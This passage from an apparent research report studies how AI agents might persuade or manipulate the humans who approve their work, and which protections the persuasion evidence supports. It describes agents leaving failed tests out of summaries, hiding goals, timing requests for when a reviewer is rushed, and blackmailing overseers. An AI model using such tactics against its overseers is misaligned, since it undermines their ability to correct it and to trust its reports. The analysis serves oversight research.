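This experiment also had no group without an AI, but its design largely makes up for that. The AI's ranking was unrelated to the participant's, so someone who reshuffled the companies for other reasons would on average end up no closer to it. This makes 0.98 a fair estimate of the generic effect. The profile added 0.50, an amplification of 51% (interval roughly 8% to 110%).

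Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company, and here the profile added almost nothing to the AI's influence. The AI's first choice gained 27.4 points relative to its last choice without the profile and 27.6 points with it, an amplification of about 1%. This estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from roughly −35% to +35%. The results may differ because a ranking can flip when two companies are nearly level, even if their ratings hardly move. An approval is more like a ranking in this respect, since a small push can change a close decision.

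The two experiments may disagree because the personal details were relevant to only one of the decisions. Someone's age and income are good reasons to prefer a steadier or a riskier investment, but a love of gardening has no bearing on how much a city should spend on flood risks. Most approval requests are more like the flood decision. For example, whether a database change will lose data doesn't depend on who reviews it. A profile might help an agent more when a request partly concerns the overseer's own preferences, such as how often the agent should interrupt her.

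I would therefore not apply the 51% directly to overseers, though it is too large to ignore. It measures the gain over a generic AI that already had each person's initial ranking and written reasons, so it doesn't capture the effect of all personal data. As in several earlier trials, the profile also came with extra instructions, which could account for part of the gain.

### How overseers differ from trial participants

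The table gives the likely direction of each difference. Most of the entries on amplification are inferences, because few studies have tested them.

| Compared with a typical trial participant, an overseer often has | Total effect of persuasion | Amplification from personal data |
|---|---|---|
| More expertise | Smaller | No clear change |
| No view yet on a new request | Larger | Smaller |
| A firm rule or a known objection | Smaller | Larger |
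| More at stake | Probably smaller | Probably smaller |
| Less time for each decision | Probably larger | Larger |
| Longer contact with the system | Possibly larger | Possibly larger |
| Only the system's word for the facts | Much larger | Smaller |

**Expertise.** Experts are harder to mislead, but an AI can still mislead them often. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, a drop of about 60 points. Very experienced radiologists went from 82.3% to 45.5%, a drop of about 37 points. Part of each drop arises because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, so the harm from wrong suggestions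 is smaller than the full drop.

In the stock experiment, investors who called themselves beginners or intermediate moved 1.40 toward the AI's ranking, and more experienced investors moved 0.96. The difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Experience also made no reliable difference to how much the profile added to that movement, but with only 88 experienced investors, the study could easily have missed an effect.

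Familiarity with AI may protect people less than knowledge of the subject does. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how well they knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination". People who reported knowing more rated the assistant as less honest and more biased, but they were more likely to reject the experts' budget after talking to it. They may have been overconfident in their ability to judge its arguments, but the researchers did not test this, and self-reported knowledge may partly measure confidence.

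**Prior views.** A voter usually has an opinion about immigration before a chatbot brings it up. An overseer may have no opinion about an unfamiliar code change, much like the participants who had never heard of Harborview. Personal data should then add less, because the agent has no recorded objection to address. But if she has always refused changes without a backup, generic persuasion is harder, and the agent can learn from her record what it needs to address.

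The stock experiment only partly supports this reasoning. People who started further from the AI's ranking moved further toward it, mostly because they had more room to move. The profile did not help the AI significantly more with people who disagreed than with people who mostly agreed. However, the profile covered people's circumstances and values and did not include a history of what they had refused.

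Even people with a clear view may not defend it against an AI. In Tomaino's study, participants who believed they were talking to an AI raised fewer objections and gave in more on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Tomaino explains that they saw little point in trying to change its mind. In pilot studies, people described AI as unable to hold an opinion, or as having one that was hard-coded.

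Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, and its explanation may fit overseers less well. A coding agent usually rewrites its code when reviewers object, so they have a practical reason to argue. If they stay silent anyway, they resist generic persuasion less. The agent would also learn less about them from the conversation, which could make stored data about them more valuable.

### Stakes and time

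The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that being wrong has worse consequences for people in real life than in an experiment. This should make an overseer more careful and reduce the total persuasive effect. Contextualization is supposed to give people a reason to think about a message, so it may also add less for overseers who already have one, such as an engineer who will be blamed for an outage.

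High stakes can also make an overseer less cautious. If a reviewer delays a release, her colleagues complain the same day, while a bad approval may do no harm for months, so she has a personal reason to accept an argument for approval. Organizations differ in how they treat delays and mistakes, so experiments with small cash rewards can't show whether the pressure to approve is stronger than the pressure to be careful.

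Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which studies AI assistance for pathologists, notes that earlier studies disagree and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The evidence on effort is clearer. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of an AI. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favorably. Overseers face similar extra work if they can approve with one click but have to write a paragraph to refuse.

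Time pressure probably increases amplification, whatever it does to the total effect. An overseer with an hour can read the whole case and find the argument that matters to her, but one who reads only three lines sees only the arguments the agent puts there, so it matters more that the agent picks the right ones for her.

### When the system supplies the facts

Participants in political trials usually know something about the issue and can look up the rest later. An overseer may have only the agent's summary of thousands of lines of code. Bengio and colleagues' table of persuasion experiments includes one by Benton and colleagues at Anthropic in which 108 people had half an hour, documents of 40,000 words and a $30 incentive. The AI raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. Few people can read 40,000 words carefully in half an hour, so the participants would have had to rely heavily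 on the AI.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI advisers with hidden goals on 233 people. Participants considered several hypothetical situations, involving either purchases or personal problems, and rated four options for each before and after talking to an assistant. One option was best and the other three were harmful. One version of the assistant tried to help, a second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips.

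| Share of cases in which people switched to a harmful option | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28% (36% in the abstract) | 61% (62% in the abstract) | 60% |
| Personal problems | 13% | 42% | 42% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for purchases, and in both the hidden goal added at least about 27 points. The tactics had no measurable further effect, but they made the assistant more conspicuous. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of participants whose assistant used the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful.

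Sabour and colleagues did not compare assistants with and without personal data, but their result makes it plausible that refining a message adds little when people already depend on the adviser. An agent that can leave a failed test out of its summary doesn't need to know the reviewer's personality to get approval. But the study's participants had no reason to expect a trick, whereas checking for mistakes is part of an overseer's job.

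Explanations don't reliably solve this problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they accompanied, although a fair number contained errors. These studies, too, measured reliance on a system that was wrong and didn't vary the information it had about the clinician.

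### Whether longer contact makes people easier to persuade

Bengio and colleagues write that recent research suggests AI systems are more persuasive when people interact with them for longer and in more personal ways. That seems to contradict the largest trials, in which personal data produced small gains. The claim appears in a summary box with no study cited beside it, so its support has to come from the rest of that section.

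The evidence cited here on personal content is mixed. Early experiments by Simchon and colleagues and by Matz and colleagues found gains of about 3 percentage points, but they mostly measured how persuasive people found an ad. Hackenburg and Margetts found small or null effects, as did Argyle and colleagues, and the conversation trials found a gain of 0.43 points. These studies measured opinions directly, so they deserve more weight.

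The section's table includes both single messages and conversations of two or more turns. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were clearly more persuasive than single messages, but they lasted only about nine minutes. For attachment that develops over time, the section cites a paper by Kirk and colleagues, which argues that relationships between people and AI need more study but doesn't measure persuasion. The claim in the box is therefore reasonable as a comparison of conversations with single messages, but these sources don't show that using an assistant for a year makes an overseer easier to persuade.

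Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of relationship advice is more informative about repeated contact. The questionnaire group was at first less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, but the gap roughly halved by the fifth day. If both trends continued in a straight line, the questionnaire group would overtake the control group in the second week. Nobody has tested this, and such trends often flatten.

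Most participants also became less comfortable asking human experts for advice over the five days. The exception was the questionnaire group, possibly because its chatbot seemed more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the study can't show that chatbots caused the decline. If they did, an overseer in longer contact with an agent might stop asking her colleagues and hear only the agent's account. This could increase the agent's total persuasive effect, but would have little to do with personal data.

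### What amplification could mean over 200 decisions

An example with entirely assumed inputs shows how much these uncertainties matter. Without any persuasion, an overseer who decides on 200 requests gets 2% of them wrong, or 4 errors. If the agent argues for the wrong decision every time and its generic messages raise her error rate by 10 percentage points, to 12%, she makes 24 errors.

If personal data amplify the agent's effect by 5%, similar to the estimate from the large conversation trials, the effect rises from 10 points to 10.5 and the overseer makes 25 errors. If they amplify it by 50%, close to the result for stock rankings, the effect rises to 15 points and she makes 34 errors.

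The assumed 10 points are as uncertain as the amplification. Trials have often found opinion shifts of about that size, but a shift of 10 points on a rating scale is not the same as 10 more wrong decisions in every 100. The table also includes a case where the overseer resists well and one where her error rate rises by 37 points, which is how far the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell.

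| Assumed effect of generic persuasion | Errors with generic messages | With 5% amplification | With 50% amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 points | 24 | 25 | 34 |
| 37 points | 78 | 82 | 115 |

The number of errors depends more on the effect of generic messages than on whether personal data amplifies that effect by 5% or 50%. It also depends on how often the agent tries to persuade the overseer. If the agent argued for the wrong decision in only 10 of the 200 cases, generic messages with an effect of 10 percentage points would add one error on average. Personal data would add another 0.05 errors at 5% amplification, or 0.5 at 50%.

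The extra errors would be hard to notice. When the expected number is 24, chance typically moves the count up or down by 4 or 5. An audit of this overseer's decisions could not reveal a rise from 24 errors to 25, and might not clearly reveal a rise to 34.

The illustration also lets us compare taking personal data away from the agent with making the overseer harder to persuade in general. If amplification is 5%, removing the data prevents 1 of the 25 errors, while halving the agent's whole persuasive effect prevents about 10. If amplification is 50%, removing the data prevents 10 of the 34 errors, and halving the whole effect prevents 15.

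## Which protections the evidence supports

An organization can withhold its overseers' data from an AI system, check the system's claims independently, warn the overseers, or train them to notice manipulation. How much each measure could help depends on which part of the persuasive effect it can remove.

### Withholding data and checking facts

If amplification is *a*, personal data account for a/(1 + a) of the total effect of a personalized message, which is about 5% when amplification is 5% and a third when it is 50%. Withholding the data can remove at most this share. It may remove less, because a model can infer traits from ordinary text, including the review comments an agent needs to fix its code.

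In the conversation trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the generic chatbots could also learn something about people from what they wrote. The 0.43 percentage point gain from personalization is therefore a fair estimate of how much withholding a short profile would reduce persuasion in a nine-minute conversation.

Independent checking could remove part of the generic effect, which is usually larger than the effect added by personal data and seems to come mainly from the information an AI supplies. Suppose an agent makes 20 claims for a change, and each contributes equally to its persuasive effect. If a check leads the reviewer to disregard one false claim, it removes 5% of the effect, about as much as withholding personal data would if the data amplified the effect by 5%. Disregarding five false claims would remove a quarter of the effect.

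The evidence for checking an agent's claims is indirect, since the trials described so far did not test it on overseers. A check could expose the invented claims that listeners in the expert trials mostly failed to spot, but it would not help against claims that are true but one-sided. An agent can also leave things out, so the checker has to look at the test results directly, because asking the same agent for a second explanation only gives it another chance to persuade.

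### Warnings about targeting

Carrella and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a warning can remove the advantage of personalized messages. They recruited people with unusually high or low scores for openness to experience and showed each 15 political ads that had run on Facebook in the United Kingdom. Five ads were a poor match for the person's openness and ten were a good match. Five of the good matches came with a pop-up warning that the person had to close. In the two later studies, the warning said that the ad appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you", probably as a result of psychological microtargeting.

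People rated how persuasive each ad was on a five-point scale.

| Study | Participants | Advantage of targeted ads | Reduction from the warning | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 37% |

The reduction was statistically significant only in the last study, and narrowly so (P = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful effect.

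Targeted ads kept most of their advantage when people were warned, but the paper's claim of "no meaningful effect" is too strong. Its equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, treated any change of less than 0.126 points as negligible. That limit is more than half of the targeting advantage in every study, so a warning could remove half of the advantage and still count as having no effect. Pooling the three estimates gives a reduction of about 0.04 points, or roughly a quarter of the advantage.

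The studies also measured ratings, not changes of opinion. The non-targeted ads may have done worse partly because they were a poor match for the reader. The researchers add that people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the ad was right for them. The personality data came from surveys that participants had knowingly filled in, which may have made the targeting seem acceptable. An engineer who learns that an agent has been using her private email might react more strongly.

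### Training people to notice

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, found that people who learned about their own personality became better at spotting ads targeted to it. But Carrella and colleagues point out that the study did not measure whether those people were any harder to persuade.

The stock-ranking experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* gives a reason to doubt that noticing personalization protects people from it. Participants easily noticed when the AI tailored its arguments to their lives, and the groups differed by 1.46 standard deviations in how personalized they found the arguments. The personalized AI still changed more rankings than the generic one. An investor can recognize that an argument is personalized without knowing whether it is wrong.

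The evidence for general education about AI is no stronger. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that it reduces manipulation, and note that people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived as others. Puppart and Aru found that a short AI literacy course did not reduce people's reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Longer training on an overseer's own tasks might work better, especially if it taught her how to check an agent's claims.

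### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

The warning with the strongest result disclosed the AI's goal. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. A third saw no label, a third saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and the rest saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its goal.

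| Disclosure | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Also showing people the instructions reduced the persuasive effect by 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). That reduction is about 16 times what personal data added in the conversation trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had been persuasive. People who saw the instructions also argued back more.

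Other disclosures have done much less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people who saw it felt about as sure that they were in the right as those who didn't, and were no more willing to make amends. A small benefit remains possible, since the interval for how right people felt extends to a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations.

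In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered shoppers toward certain books. Telling shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products, and labeling those products "Sponsored", did not protect them adequately. A full explanation afterward reduced the share who kept their choice by only about 5 percentage points.

The banner about sycophancy was vague, while the card with the chatbot's instructions showed people exactly what to watch for. This difference in detail may explain part of the gap between those two studies' results. It explains the shopping result less well, because the labels there showed which products the chatbot was promoting. Shoppers may have been happy with a book even though the chatbot was promoting it.

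Disclosure has a more basic limit for overseers. An organization can show a reviewer the instructions it gave an agent, but it can't disclose a goal that the agent acquired in training without anyone knowing. A standing notice that the agent might have such a goal would be closer to the vague warnings, and it could lose its effect over hundreds of requests. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes that people start to treat repeated warnings as background text and may read a disclaimer about possible errors as a sign of honesty.

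Resistance to persuasion is also different from good judgment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far people's views moved, which doesn't show whether they got better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. A reviewer who discounts everything an agent writes will approve fewer good changes as well as fewer bad ones.

### Other reasons to limit what an agent knows

The case for withholding personal data is stronger when the aim is to prevent coercion rather than persuasion. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent able to act in the world could blackmail people. An agent can't threaten to reveal a secret it doesn't have, so withholding compromising information could prevent this kind of threat entirely. Privacy is another reason to withhold data, since an engineer may not want a coding agent to read her email even if it never uses the contents against her.

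The trials did not test an agent with a year of someone's messages and decisions, and that uncertainty adds to the case for protections. In the earlier example of 200 decisions, personal data added 1 error at 5% amplification and 10 at 50%. An organization that gives the higher figure a 10% chance and the lower one 90% should expect 1.9 extra errors, more than half of them from the possibility of 50% amplification.

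But context also helps an assistant explain a change in terms the overseer knows, and in Kelley and Riedl's tests it made advice more likely to challenge how a user saw a problem. If amplification is only 5%, one extra error caused by poorer explanations would cancel the benefit of withholding data across all 200 decisions.

It therefore makes more sense to base an agent's access to personal data on what its work requires than to ban all such data by default. The entries below are judgments, since the experiments did not compare these kinds of data.

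| Data about the overseer | Value for the agent's work | Main risk | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and technical background | Clearer explanations | Small gain in persuasion | Share |
| Her objections to the current request | Needed to fix the problem | Better arguments for a bad change | Share, and check the fix |
| Past approvals and response times | Usually small | Asking when she is least careful | Withhold |
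| Private email and calendar | Small for a coding agent | Threats, and requests timed for when she is rushed | Withhold |

An assistant that manages a reviewer's calendar needs to see it, but the organization can keep that assistant separate from the agent whose work she approves. The organization can also choose the reviewer for each request instead of letting the agent choose, so that the agent gains nothing from knowing which reviewer is easiest to persuade.

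### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation, but it doesn't ban personalized persuasion as such. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques (amended text in Osborne Clarke, 2026). The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

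The ban could apply if an agent deceived a hospital engineer into approving a change that endangered patients, because the harm can fall on someone other than the person deceived. The ban would be much harder to apply to an agent that used the engineer's history to choose among accurate arguments.

Another ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but not those due to being tired or in a hurry. The rule closest to overseers' data prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't mention a person's decisions or working habits, so an agent could, without inferring any emotion, keep a detailed record of when a reviewer approves requests.

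These bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. A year after they took effect, authorities had announced no enforcement actions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The amendments of July 2026 left the manipulation bans in place. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months and added two bans, covering sexual images made without consent and child abuse material, that apply from December 2, 2026.

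The amendments also weakened a duty that affects overseers directly. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to help staff develop it, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The evidence for literacy training is weak, so this change may matter less for persuasion than it seems.

Since August 2, 2026, the Act has also required providers of chatbots to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI. This kind of disclosure made no difference in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model because those rules, which don't apply to AI chatbots, require advertisers to explain the logic of their targeting when they use personal data.

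The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, protects overseers' data as it does anyone else's. But neither it nor the AI Act sets a specific limit on what information an AI system may have about its overseers.

### Company frameworks

The EU also has a *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code requires providers of the most advanced models to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes targeting high-stakes decision-makers and mentions personalized targeting as a method. That could cover an overseer with enough responsibility. The code calls for companies to assess and reduce the risk, but it doesn't restrict particular data.

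Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and places it under misuse, which it defines as bad actors using a model to cause harm. An agent that persuades its own overseer without anyone directing it falls outside that definition.

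A separate threshold in the same document covers models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. A model could do that by persuading an overseer, but the threshold doesn't mention this route, and an evaluation that tests only for technical ways around oversight could miss persuasion.

In April 2025, OpenAI instead removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how it handles severe risks. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who called the decision a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher told the magazine that the decision was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate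 before release.

Harmful manipulation has since returned in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules. The framework lists it as one of four systemic risks, and it is the only one without defined risk levels. OpenAI says monitoring after release may be the best way to address it. The company's definition focuses on influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework treats evading a developer's or user's controls as part of a separate risk, loss of control.

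Monitoring after release makes sense for influence operations, because they have to reach an audience to succeed and often leave public traces. It is less suited to protecting overseers, whose approvals leave no such traces. Testing before release is also more practical for overseers. A company could ask reviewers to judge good and bad requests from an agent, randomly vary what the agent knows about each reviewer, and count the bad requests they approve.
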